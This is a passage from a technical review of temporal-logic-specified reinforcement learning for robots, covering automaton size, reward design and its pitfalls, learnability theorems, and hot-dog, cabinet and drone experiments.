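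Later work has weakened the case against STL. *TGPO* (2025) breaks an STL formula into subgoals and constraints and adds information about them to the robot's state. The robot then receives frequent rewards for each stage, and TGPO's developers argue that people can trace its progress to parts of the formula. The method still needs a decomposition into stages, which supports Li and colleagues' view of what a readable reward requires, but this requirement is no longer a reason to avoid STL.

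### How large the automata become

The cooking task in the hot dog demonstration has eight template-level steps. The robot switches on the grill, puts the sausage on it, returns to its home position, waits, puts the sausage in the bun, applies ketchup, switches off the grill and returns home again. The compiler discards this hierarchy and produces a single automaton with 22 nodes and 43 edges. The automaton for the serving task has 8 nodes and 22 edges. Li and colleagues consider these sizes manageable but warn that automata can grow rapidly as formulas become more complex, which also complicates the reward.

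How fast the automaton grows depends on the type of task. Visiting ten places in a fixed order requires only eleven states, one for each possible number of places visited, from zero to ten. Visiting the same places in any order requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because the automaton needs a separate state for each possible set of visited places, even though the English instruction is just as short. In the worst case, growth is double-exponential in the number of basic predicates, according to *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*. A bound of the form 2^(2ⁿ) gives 256 states for three predicates, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five.

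Li and colleagues suggest keeping several small automata, such as one per template, instead of one large one. For the ten places in any order, this would mean ten two-state automata, which an observer could read as a checklist.

Another solution is to build each state of the automaton only when the robot reaches it, as Abate and colleagues' software does. They tested it on tasks with several alternative sequences of four steps, each with something to avoid throughout. In two environments, the complete automata had on average 1,072 and 1,162 states, and more than 6,000 transitions. The software built about seven states per run. A competing method that analyses the entire automaton in advance produced no action within ten minutes. The robots using Abate and colleagues' software completed 91% of runs in a grid world and 79% in a simulated navigation task.

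This is also the more practical way for a person to follow a large task. Someone watching one run would have to read only about seven labels, instead of taking in a diagram with a thousand states. The labels can still be long, because the remaining formula includes every alternative still open.

The *Actor-Predictor* method does not use an automaton. It trains a second neural network to estimate how likely the robot is to satisfy the formula, given everything the robot has done so far, and passes that network's internal features to the policy. This also works for tasks that no finite automaton can represent, such as doing one thing any number of times and then another thing the same number of times. In the experiments, the features contained enough information to reconstruct the automaton's state. But they are numbers with no guard or remaining formula attached, so a person would need another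 tool to find out which step the robot is on.

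## What has been proved about policies trained on formulas

The labels on an automaton describe a task, and they describe the robot only if its policy tends to carry out that task. The claim that the robot is pursuing a formula therefore needs support from facts about the policy. Several theorems provide such support, but their conditions are hard to meet on a real robot.

### What acceptance guarantees

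An automaton accepts a finite trajectory if the trajectory ends in a final state. Li and colleagues rely on the standard result that every TLTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the trajectories satisfying the formula. A robot whose run ends in a final state has therefore satisfied its formula. This holds for any policy, including one that moves at random.

Acceptance thus reliably shows that a finished run satisfied the formula, but it does not predict how the next run will go. That depends on the policy's satisfaction probability, the chance that a run satisfies the formula given the randomness in the environment. Ideally, training would maximise this probability, but it maximises the return instead, and the two goals can conflict.

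Li and colleagues argue informally that they coincide. The guard reward rises as the robot nears the exit from its current stage, so they reason that the robot will leave one stage after another and eventually reach the final state.

### A robot that earns more by not finishing

The following counterexample is this reference's own calculation. A robot must enter region A and then region C, discs of radius 1 centred at (3, 0) and (6, 0). It starts at (1.999, 0), just outside A, and moves at most 0.1 per step. The reward at each step is the robustness of the next guard at the robot's new position. Rewards are undiscounted, with no bonus for finishing. A run ends when the robot reaches C or after 500 steps, the limit Li and colleagues set for their cooking task.

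If the robot stands still, it is 1.001 from A's centre, so the reward at each step is 1 − 1.001 = −0.001. Over 500 steps the return is −0.5.

If the robot drives straight to C, its first step takes it into A, and it receives a reward of 0.099. The stage changes, and the robot is now far from its new target. Over the next 29 steps, the reward rises from −2.801 to −0.001 in increments of 0.1, for a total of −40.6. The last step enters C and gives a reward of 0.099, so the return is −40.4.

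| Behaviour | Completes the task? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still just outside A | No | −0.5 |
| Drive straight through A to C | Yes | −40.4 |
| Follow A's edge round to the far side, step in, drive to C | Yes | −4.4 |

The third route has about the smallest total penalty of any route that finishes, because the robot receives almost no penalty while it follows A's edge from outside, and it enters A only where C is closest. But standing still has a higher return. Discounting doesn't help either. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, standing still returns about −0.1 and the straight drive about −37.

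The policy with the highest return under this reward would keep the robot a millimetre from A for the whole run, if the units are metres, and an observer would see the label "go to A" throughout. The label would describe the automaton correctly but mislead the observer about what the robot is doing. Training doesn't always find this policy, so a robot trained on this reward may still finish its task, but the reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

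### Repairing the reward

The simplest fix is to drop the guard reward and give an undiscounted reward of 1 if the robot satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The expected return then equals the probability of satisfying the formula. The drawback, as with any reward given only for completion, is that the robot rarely receives it early in training.

Adding a completion bonus to the guard reward works less well. In the example, a bonus of 5 makes finishing worthwhile, but the robot still takes the detour round A because it collects the same bonus on either route. If the gap between the two regions were 2 units instead of 1, the robot would lose at least about 19 in reward by finishing. The bonus would then be too small, and the designer would again have to tune it by hand.

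Potential-based shaping, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives frequent feedback without this problem. The designer assigns a number, called the potential, to every combination of position and stage, and the robot's reward at each step is the change in potential. In the example, the potential could be the robustness of A minus 3 before the robot has visited A, and the robustness of C afterwards. Subtracting 3, the distance from A's near edge to C's near edge, keeps the potential from dropping when the robot enters A from the left. Each step of the straight drive then gives a reward of 0.1, for a total of 3.1, while standing still gives 0.

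These shaping rewards add up to the potential at the end of the run minus the potential at the start. If every run starts in the same place and the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every run, the total is the same for all policies. Shaping then can't change which policy is best, and the ranking of policies depends only on the completion reward of 1.

The condition on the end of the run is necessary. Suppose one policy always stops 0.1 short of C, while another completes the task half the time and otherwise never moves. Without the condition, the first collects 2.9 from shaping and the second averages (3.1 + 1)/2 = 2.05, so the policy that never finishes scores higher. With the condition, both collect 3.0 from shaping, and the second scores 0.5 higher overall.

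Li and colleagues themselves name potential-based rewards as the remedy for automata with loops between stages. The potential returns to its starting value after each loop, so without discounting, these rewards cancel and the robot gains nothing by repeating the loop. The hovering example shows that their original reward can fail even without loops.

### Rewards that match the formula

Some tasks never end, such as "visit the charger again and again". For these, a Büchi automaton accepts any infinite trajectory that passes through accepting states infinitely often. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) constructs a reward for such automata and proves that it leads to the highest possible probability of satisfying the specification.

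They use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, in which the only free choices are jumps from an initial part to an accepting part. Take the formula F G a ∨ F G b, which means "eventually stay in a forever, or eventually stay in b forever". No finite part of a run can show that the robot will stay in a forever, so the automaton has one jump that commits the run to "a from now on" and another that does the same for b. The policy chooses when to jump, and it can't undo a wrong choice during the same run.

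These jumps make the display harder to read. Bozkurt and colleagues describe a policy that jumps too early, so the automaton rejects its trajectories even though they satisfy the formula. A person watching this policy would wrongly conclude that the robot had failed. There is always another policy that produces the same trajectories with correctly timed jumps, so the best achievable probability is unaffected.

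The reward has two discount factors. A visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts all later rewards by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. A robot that visits an accepting state every ten steps forever then has a return of about 0.99, while one that makes five such visits and stops has a return of at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. The return is close to 1 when the robot satisfies the formula and close to 0 when it fails, unless it makes many visits before stopping. The average return therefore approximates the probability of satisfying the formula.

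Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact as both factors approach 1, provided γ does so much faster. They also prove that, above some threshold below 1, any policy that maximises the return also maximises the satisfaction probability. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to such a policy if the MDP is finite and training continues indefinitely.

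Earlier rewards built from automata lacked this property. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the 2014 method of Sadigh and colleagues could produce a policy that fails to satisfy the formula even when another policy would satisfy it almost surely, and a later method had a similar flaw.

The highest possible probability of satisfying a formula may still be low. In one of the test grids, the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The learned policy avoids a shortcut beside an unsafe cell and takes a longer route that reaches safety almost surely. From two other cells, however, even the best policy satisfies the formula only 80% of the time.

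### Why no discount factor suits every environment

The threshold for the discount factor depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the robot doesn't know. In work with Alur, Bansal and Bastani included in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan (2023) proves that even for "eventually reach the goal", no reward machine with a fixed discount factor below 1 picks out the right policy under all transition probabilities.

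The proof compares a quick, risky route with a slow, certain one. Suppose the quick route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good, while the slow route has a 1% chance of arriving at each step, so it always succeeds eventually but takes 100 steps on average. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the quick route is worth 0.89 and the slow one about 0.50, so the robot takes the quick route. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values are 0.90 and 0.91, so it takes the slow one. But if the slow route takes 1,000 steps on average, its value at that discount factor falls to 0.50, and the robot takes the quick route again.

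Averaging the reward over an unlimited run, instead of discounting it, solves the problem for "eventually reach" and "always avoid". For "again and again" tasks, Jothimurugan proves that no single reward machine that uses average rewards and reads only the task's labels works in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that a machine tailored to the known states and actions can work for every LTL formula, as long as the reward has a finite memory. Without memory, translating formulas into such rewards is impossible in general.

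### Why no fixed amount of training is enough

The usual standard for guarantees about how long to train is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. It requires that, after a number of samples the designer can calculate in advance, the policy is close to the best with high probability. The calculation may use the number of states and actions and the desired accuracy, but not the unknown transition probabilities.

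Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula has such a guarantee across all environments if and only if its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. "Stay in A for two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter D" don't. Neither do the natural formulas for three classic control exercises, including G up ("always up") for balancing a pole on a cart.

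The argument uses a robot with two possible actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The robot doesn't know which action is which. Repeating the right one is certain to reach the goal eventually, but until the robot has reached either the goal or the dead end, it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For 90% confidence, this means 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough.

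Yang and colleagues also ran published algorithms on this problem, including that of Bozkurt and colleagues, with p ranging from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. This is consistent with Bozkurt and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees the right policy only in the limit and gives no bound on the number of samples needed to reach it.

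Alur and colleagues independently reached a weaker version of the same result. The proof in Jothimurugan's dissertation, which covers "always avoid" formulas, relies on the sensitivity of these formulas to tiny errors. A robot that never slips into D satisfies "always avoid D" with probability 1. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into D at each step, it will almost surely violate the formula over an unlimited run. No practical amount of data can reliably distinguish a chance of zero from a sufficiently small one.

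The discounted substitutes are easier to learn. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective has a finite-sample guarantee if a long enough initial part of any run determines the run's score to any desired accuracy. This covers discounted reward machines and Bozkurt and colleagues' reward with fixed discount factors. A designer can therefore calculate how much training is enough to nearly maximise the reward. But whether the reward ranks policies in the same order as the formula still depends on the unknown threshold.

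*Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends finite-sample guarantees to a policy that receives an automaton as input and must handle many tasks. Any algorithm with such a guarantee for ordinary MDPs also has one for this larger problem. This result also concerns rewards, so it doesn't remove the obstacle for LTL.

Algorithms with finite-sample guarantees do exist when enough is known about the environment, for example when an engineer can vouch that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand. Yang and colleagues also list the option of an algorithm that stops after a set time and reports how far from optimal its policy might be. In the worst case, it reports that the policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within 1 of the best possible, which is uninformative because it is true of every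 policy.

### Guarantees in the limit

Weaker guarantees are possible without such knowledge. The 2024 paper on average rewards proves that an algorithm can learn any LTL objective in the limit, meaning that the probability that its policies satisfy the objective converges to the best possible value. Every policy the algorithm produces could still be slightly worse than the best.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, prove a stronger result for tasks of the form "eventually reach a target state". With probability 1, their algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage on. In stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. The assumption may be wrong in early stages, but it eventually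 becomes correct and stays correct. A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so there is a gap between the best of them and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, any policy within that error must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

The result applies to LTLf tasks because satisfying an LTLf formula means reaching an accepting state of its automaton. General LTL tasks also reduce to reaching a suitable set of states.

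The remaining difficulty is knowing when the last failure has happened. A robot can have an optimal policy long before its training algorithm can confirm it. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap between policies, but the bound is tiny. For a problem the size of Bozkurt and colleagues' first grid, with 80 combined states, four actions and probabilities in tenths, it is about 10⁻⁸⁸¹. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy settled much sooner than this bound suggests, at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, however, the algorithm's upper and lower estimates of the success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

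### Tasks with a deadline

A deadline removes the hardest cases, because very rare transitions are unlikely to occur before it and so no longer matter much. Suppose the robot with two actions must reach the goal within 500 steps, and p is one in a million. Even the right action then succeeds with a probability of only 0.0005, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most 0.0005. Similarly, if the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into D at each step, it has a 99.95% chance of avoiding D for 500 steps.

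Yang and colleagues prove the positive half of their theorem by pairing the environment with the formula's progress, rewarding satisfaction, and applying an existing finite-sample guarantee for runs of fixed length. The task must include the deadline. LTLf and TLTL formulas apply to finite trajectories, but if those trajectories can be arbitrarily long, "eventually reach the goal" is as hard to learn as it is over infinite ones. With a deadline, the best action can also depend on how much time is left, so an observer may need to know that as well as the current stage.

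Jothimurugan notes that many robot tasks only need to run for a fixed, finite time, and that PAC learning is then possible with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. He adds that such a simple reward is usually impractical for complex tasks. A finite-sample guarantee can still require far more samples than anyone could collect.

These learning guarantees also assume finitely many states and actions. None of them applies directly to Li and colleagues' cooking experiment, where the state consists of 45 real numbers and the policy is a neural network. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* replaces the automaton with a learned predictor and proves that some optimal policy uses only the robot's state and the predictor's features. The theorem doesn't show that training finds such a policy. It also assumes that, in any physical state,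 different stages of the task have clearly different chances of success. This assumption could fail if two stages require visiting different regions and the robot is halfway between those regions and can reach both equally easily.

A separate guarantee covers prohibitions. The control barrier function filter never lets the robot use up its whole safety margin, so a robot that starts outside D stays outside it at every time step, even with an untrained policy. The proof assumes that the model of the robot's motion is correct and that a suitable correction exists within the robot's limits at every step. It covers "always avoid D" but doesn't show that the robot will ever reach C.

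## Demonstrations on physical and simulated robots

The learning guarantees don't cover a neural network controlling a physical arm, so researchers have to run the robot to find out whether it satisfies its formula. Their experiments also give some indication of whether named stages are useful in practice, such as for working out why a robot is failing.

### Placing toast

In the earliest of these demonstrations, the toaster task from 2016, Li and colleagues trained the policy on the Baxter robot itself. They removed the toaster during training, so the hand could pass through the space where it would normally stand, with a penalty that grew the deeper the hand went. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, each about six seconds long, or roughly 80 minutes of movement. In ten trials afterwards, the policy trained on the formula succeeded every time. The policy trained on the hand-written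 reward failed because it had not learned when to open the gripper.

Ten trials is a small sample. A policy that works 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers tuned the hand-written reward, and an exhaustive search for the best coefficients wasn't feasible on a physical robot. In simulation, where they could search more systematically, a well-tuned hand-written reward did about as well as the formula when an arm had to reach one goal past two obstacles. The formula had a clear advantage only when the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order.

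### Cooking and serving hot dogs

In 2019, Li and colleagues tried a much longer task, in which a Jaco arm with seven joints cooked hot dogs and a Baxter robot served them once there was a customer. The Jaco arm followed the eight-step recipe, from switching on the grill to returning home. Motion-capture cameras tracked the grill, the ketchup bottle and three plates, and a webcam with object-recognition software checked for a finished hot dog. A green plate in the serving area counted as a customer.

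The researchers trained both policies entirely in simulation on a rented cloud machine with eight virtual processors, spending six hours on cooking and three on serving. At the start of each run, they moved the plates and the ketchup bottle to random positions. For Baxter, they also varied whether a hot dog and a customer were present, so that it would learn to wait as well as to serve. They then ran the policies on the physical arms without further training. This was possible because the policies set only the hand's path and the gripper's movements and didn't control the joints, so differences between the simulated and real mechanics mattered less.

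Li and colleagues illustrate one run of the two arms with a series of snapshots. Each snapshot shows a moment when a predicate or a stage changed, and its label gives the stage and the guard that had just become true. Readers who know what the labels mean can follow both arms through their tasks.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team trained policies for the same amount of time with the automaton alone, with the automaton and the control barrier function (CBF) filter, with the automaton and the knowledge base, and with all three. They ran each policy 30 times with the objects in new positions and counted a trial as a success if the trajectory had positive robustness for the whole formula.

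The filter clearly raised the success rate in both tasks. According to Li and colleagues, this is because a robot with the filter didn't have to learn which areas to avoid, and its training runs lasted longer, since a violation ended the run when there was no filter. The filter also kept the robot within its safety margins throughout training, while a robot that only received penalties violated those margins and improved gradually.

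The knowledge base also helped, more in serving than in cooking, because the serving automaton branches according to whether a hot dog and a customer are present. The cooking automaton is nearly a single sequence of steps, so there is little to prune.

The team also compared these policies with two methods that learn from examples. They steered each simulated robot by remote control to record 200 demonstrations. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its trajectories from the demonstrator's. Neither method produced a policy that could cook a hot dog. GAIL had slight success at serving, and behaviour cloning had none. GAIL's trajectories looked more like the demonstrations, but the hand didn't reach its goals accurately enough for positive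 robustness.

These comparisons are weak evidence of the formula's own value. All four reinforcement-learning setups used the automaton, so nobody knows how a hand-written reward would have done at the same task. The imitation methods ran with default settings, and success was measured by the formula that the other policies had trained on. The article also gives no separate success rate for the physical arms.

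### Testing one stage at a time

The result most relevant to interpretability came from a different test. Li and colleagues had trained the robot from random starting stages, and they also chose the starting stage in testing. They could set it to "apply ketchup" without cooking anything first and watch what the robot did.

At regular intervals during training, they tested the latest policy by starting it in each stage 30 times, again with the objects in random positions. Each run lasted up to 200 time steps on the Jaco arm and 100 on Baxter. For each stage, they recorded how often the robot met the condition for moving on and how many steps it needed. The table shows the results for the Jaco arm.

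| Stage | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Switch on the grill | Slow to make progress, then improved quickly |
| q₁ | Put the sausage on the grill | Fairly easy to learn |
| q₂ | Return to the home position | Easiest to learn |
| q₃ | Wait | Not tested, since there is nothing to learn |
| q₄ | Put the sausage in the bun | Fairly easy to learn |
| q₅ | Apply ketchup | Took the most time to complete, with a lower final success rate |
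| q₆ | Switch off the grill | Slow to make progress, then improved quickly |
| q₇ | Return to the home position | Easiest to learn |

The robot has trouble with the grill switch because of how the guards are defined. When the arm has to return home, the reward depends on a distance and rises with every movement in the right direction. For the switch, the reward depends on the switch's angle, and the grill counts as on once the angle exceeds π/6 radians, or 30 degrees. If robustness is the angle minus this threshold, it stays at −0.52 wherever the hand goes until the switch moves, so the robot has to find the switch by chance. It then improves quickly, because the grill is always in the same place.

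Applying ketchup was difficult for a different reason. It has the most substeps and requires the hand to move and turn a long way. The recipe's overall success rate would not have distinguished these two problems, which need different solutions.

Li and colleagues suggest starting more training runs in the stage that holds the robot back. A designer who reads the guard might also add a clause requiring the hand to reach the switch before flipping it, which would give the robot a distance to reduce. The article reports no test of either remedy, so the explanation for the slow start rests on the definition of the reward, but it is plausible because both switch stages showed the same pattern.

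In the first stage, the Baxter robot waits for a hot dog and a customer, and the researchers counted a run as successful if the arm's movements stayed below a threshold. Baxter learned to keep still easily but took longer to learn to pick up and deliver the food.

A robot can do well at every stage and still fail at the whole task. If each of the seven learned cooking stages succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the arm would complete the full recipe in about 70% of runs. A test that starts in the middle of the recipe may also place the arm somewhere other than where the previous stage would have left it.

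### What the stage labels left out

The stage labels could be wrong because the cameras didn't track the sausage or the bun. The system inferred their locations from the positions of the plates and from where the robot had put them. If the Jaco arm had dropped the sausage on the way to the grill, the automaton could still have moved on to the next stage, and an observer would have read that the sausage was cooking. The webcam provided a later check, since Baxter would have kept waiting if no finished hot dog appeared.

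Some labels also need explaining. The recipe in English has the arm wait five minutes, while the corresponding predicate is TimePassed(s, 600). The two agree if the unit is half a second, but a reader can't tell that from the label.

Other limits concern the robot's movements. The policy planned the hand's path without accounting for whether the arm's joints could follow it closely, so performance depended on how well the arm tracked the path. The safety filter assumed that collisions depend only on the hand's position, not its orientation. Li and colleagues say the method could be extended to joint control and to more realistic motion models than the filter's linear one, but leave both to future work.

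### Changing prohibitions on a simulated and a real arm

Later researchers applied temporal-logic formulas to a wider range of robots. *Exploiting Hybrid Policy in Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Temporal Logic Manipulation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that combines task stages with a library of ready-made movements. The system's top level plans waypoints using feedback from a task written in linear temporal logic (LTL), the middle level selects a type of movement, and the bottom level sets the movement's parameters. An observer could in principle read off the robot's current movement as well as its current stage. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the system on four manipulation tasks and credit the LTL encoding with making it interpretable.

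*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) focuses on tasks whose prohibitions change from stage to stage. Its method, ACQL, extracts from each automaton state the subgoals that would advance the task and the conditions the robot must maintain to stay out of a trap state. The policy receives the subgoals as input. A second network learns to predict whether an action will eventually lead to a violation, and the robot chooses the most rewarding action among those the network predicts to be safe. Unlike the CBF filter, this method requires no model of the robot's motion, but the robot has to learn what is safe.

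The experiments compare ACQL with two earlier methods. One uses a reward machine with extra rewards for progress. The other, the Logical Options Framework, trains a separate policy for each subgoal and then works out what order to use them in. The table gives success rates for a simulated four-legged robot, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | ACQL | Logical Options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
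| Reach goal 1, then goal 2 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Reach both goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| Reach goal 1 and always avoid the obstacle | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Avoid the obstacle until goal 1, and reach goal 2 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep visiting both goals and always avoid the obstacle | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

ACQL's advantage is greatest when the task includes a prohibition. On tasks without one, the Logical Options Framework performs nearly as well, and on a simpler simulated robot it did better than ACQL at visiting two goals in order (98.8% against 83.8%). The test in the last row is weaker than its formula requires, because Manganaris and colleagues counted one complete round without a violation as a success.

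Averages can also hide how much training runs differ. On the simpler robot, ACQL had a success rate of 60% for the task in the fourth row, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over the five runs. This is only possible if three of the trained policies succeeded in every test and the other two in none. The formula and the automaton were the same for all five, so an observer could not have used them to tell which kind of policy was controlling the robot.

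Manganaris and colleagues trained a policy to move the hand of a UR5e arm to three points in order inside a storage cabinet, without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. They then ran it on a real arm in a real cabinet whose shape matched the simulation exactly. They present this as a successful first step but do not report how many physical trials they ran.

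The stages mattered a great deal for training. Because the policy knows its current subgoal, the software can reuse a failed attempt by treating the place the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Without this technique, average success fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. But the researchers didn't test the policy stage by stage to find its weaknesses, as Li and colleagues had done. Instead, they used maps of the networks' learned values to explain differences between versions of the method.

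They also acknowledge that the policy doesn't fully account for what the task requires after the current subgoals. An observer who reads the whole remaining formula may therefore expect the robot to prepare for a later step when it is only pursuing the next one.

### Showing when the robot plans to arrive

Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas often leave the timing open. For example, "Reach A₁ and A₂ within 160 steps, and avoid B for 200" doesn't specify which region to reach first. In *TGPO*, one component chooses an arrival time for each subgoal, and another, the policy, acts to meet that schedule. A critic, a network trained to estimate future reward, rates the possible schedules before the robot moves.

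The TGPO paper uses these ratings to explain the behaviour of a simulated four-legged robot. It plots the critic's rating for every combination of arrival times at A₁ and A₂. Schedules with a first arrival before about step 40 had low ratings because the robot can't reach either region that fast. Schedules with almost the same arrival time for both regions also had low ratings, because the regions are too far apart to visit in such quick succession. The plot had two areas with high ratings, one for each order of visits. When the policy was given a schedule from either area, the robot followed the corresponding route.

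This kind of display gives information that the formula lacks. An observer who sees the chosen schedule knows which region the robot plans to visit first, and can check during the run whether it is on time. But the evidence is a single example, and the developers interpreted the plot themselves.

TGPO was tested on five simulated robots, with ten formulas each, against five other methods. The version with guided sampling of schedules succeeded in 86% of runs on the quadcopter and 62% on the four-legged robot, where most of the other methods stayed below 10%. On the simplest robot, a point moving in a plane, the best of the other methods was nearly as good, with 84% against 88%.

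TGPO's reward brings back some of the hand-set numbers that formulas were supposed to replace. It adds 0.5 times a measure of closeness to the current subgoal, 20 for each subgoal completed and 20 for finishing the task, and subtracts between 1.5 and 3.5 for a violated prohibition, depending on the robot. The formula determines what these terms refer to, but the developers chose the weights. Someone who wants to know why the robot took a particular risk may therefore have to look at the weights as well as the formula. On the simplest robot, training with a reward based only on the robustness of the finished run led to a 12% success rate, compared with 89% for the full reward.

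### Giving the policy a formula instead of a stage number

A stage label that helps a person may be a poor input for a network. Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that automata-based methods usually give the policy only a number for the current stage, which carries little information about the task. Their system, LOTUS, tracks the remaining formula by progression, turns it into a graph, and trains a network to encode the graph as a list of numbers for the policy.

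LOTUS was tested on simulated robot hands that had to operate toilet lids, bins, taps and dispensers. The formula for a toilet lid requires the hand to approach, grasp and open the lid, in that order. The reported success rates are for objects that had not appeared in training.

| Information about the task | Toilet lids | Taps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| Automaton state | 58.4% | 50.9% |
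| Encoded remaining formula (LOTUS) | 72.8% | 79.4% |

In these two tasks, the automaton state was hardly better than no information, although a person could read the same three steps from it. LOTUS did much better, but its lead over the best competing encoder was smaller, at 3.3 percentage points for toilet lids, 1.7 for bins, 8.5 for taps and 6.6 for dispensers. The lead for bins was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found that most of LOTUS's advantages over other methods in two sets of navigation tasks were not significant either.

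The formula also helped the researchers describe where other policies failed. They ran several policies on four increasingly long navigation tasks and plotted the routes. The policy using the encoder from LTL2Action, the earlier method based on progression, completed most of the tasks, but it often ran out of steps at points where the formula allowed a choice, such as "yellow or red". This diagnosis is more specific than a success rate, and it depends on knowing which part of the formula was active when the robot got stuck.

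With LOTUS, the observer can read the remaining formula, while the policy receives the encoder's numerical representation of it. If the encoder gives two different formulas nearly the same numbers, the policy may treat them alike even though the display shows them correctly.

### Finding where a real drone fails

Most of these later results come from simulation. The most detailed figures for a physical robot are in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026). Its method uses a simulator that makes it possible to calculate how a small change in each action would alter the robustness of the whole run, so the policy can improve even from a failed run. The method trains 64 policies at once, sharing improvements among them while also pushing them to behave differently from one another.

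For comparison, the researchers trained three standard algorithms on rewards written with the help of Codex, a coding system from OpenAI. Each figure in the table is an average over six training runs, with 1,000 simulated tests per run.

| Task | Trained on the formula | Best of the three others |
|---|---|---|
| Drone: unlock a region, enter it, return home | 87.7% | 0.02% |
| Drone: follow a cue to one of two regions | 71.9% | 74.3% |
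| Drone: hit a ball into a target | 11.3% | 0% |
| Drone: remove two of five pillars under a plate | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Arm: follow a cue to one of two regions | 99.98% | 96.7% |
| Arm: hit a ball into a target | 35.8% | 6.7% |

In the first task, the drone must hover in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within the next two seconds, and then fly home. It must not enter the second region early. The success rate fell to 45% when the researchers kept the 64 policies but replaced the formula with the reward written using Codex, and to zero when they kept the formula but used only one policy.

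The last row shows why it helps to read the formula as well as the task name. The drone's formula requires a proper strike followed by the ball entering the target, while the arm's requires only that the ball enter the target within 2.5 seconds, so a lucky bounce would satisfy it.

Zheng and colleagues then flew a small physical drone, a Crazyflie, with policies trained in simulation. It followed the cue correctly in 37 of 60 flights. The ball task was much harder, partly because they had tightened the definition of success so that the ball had to enter the target from above. They report how far the drone got:

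| Condition met | Simulation | Real flights |
|---|---|---|
| Drone touched the ball | 25% | 20 of 60 |
| Drone made a valid strike | 3.9% | 4 of 60 |
| Drone completed the task | 0.8% | 1 of 60 |

The ball also entered the target in a second real flight, but the drone crashed after hitting the ball. From these figures, the researchers conclude that the drone had learned to make contact and sometimes to strike properly, but could not reliably send the ball to the target. As with the hot dogs, breaking the task into the conditions of its formula showed where attempts failed, which the overall success rate did not. Most attempts failed before the drone reached the ball, and four out of five contacts were not valid strikes. The researchers could count how often the drone met each condition without using an automaton.

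Another of their experiments shows that a robot can satisfy a formula that leaves its route open. A simulated drone could fly either from A to C or from B to D, and the selected policies succeeded in 99.65% of tests. Among the 64 policies in each training run, an average of 34 took the first route and 30 the second, although all had trained on the same formula. A person who understood that formula perfectly would have had little better than an even chance of predicting a given drone's route.

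### Who interpreted the stages

In the hot dog, cabinet and drone experiments, the researchers who designed the tasks also interpreted the results. They knew that q₅ meant ketchup and what counted as a valid strike. The experiments show that software can track the steps of a task on a physical robot, and that engineers who know the formula can use those steps to locate a fault. But Li and colleagues didn't test their comparison with plain English by showing the stages to a cook, a customer or another engineer and asking what the robot would do next.

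## Tests of whether the formula matches what the policy does

A formula can mislead its reader even if the robot passes every test, because a success rate doesn't reveal two possible problems. One of the clauses may never have affected what the robot did, so the robot's successes are no evidence that it would obey that clause. The robot's software may also have misjudged which predicates were true, so that the displayed stage, and even the reported success, is wrong.

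### Clauses that did no work

A formula holds vacuously when one of its clauses has no effect on whether it holds. Computer scientists have had methods for detecting vacuity in hardware and software designs since the 1990s. The usual example is G(request ⇒ F grant), which requires every request to eventually lead to a grant. A system that never receives a request satisfies this formula, regardless of how it would have responded to one.

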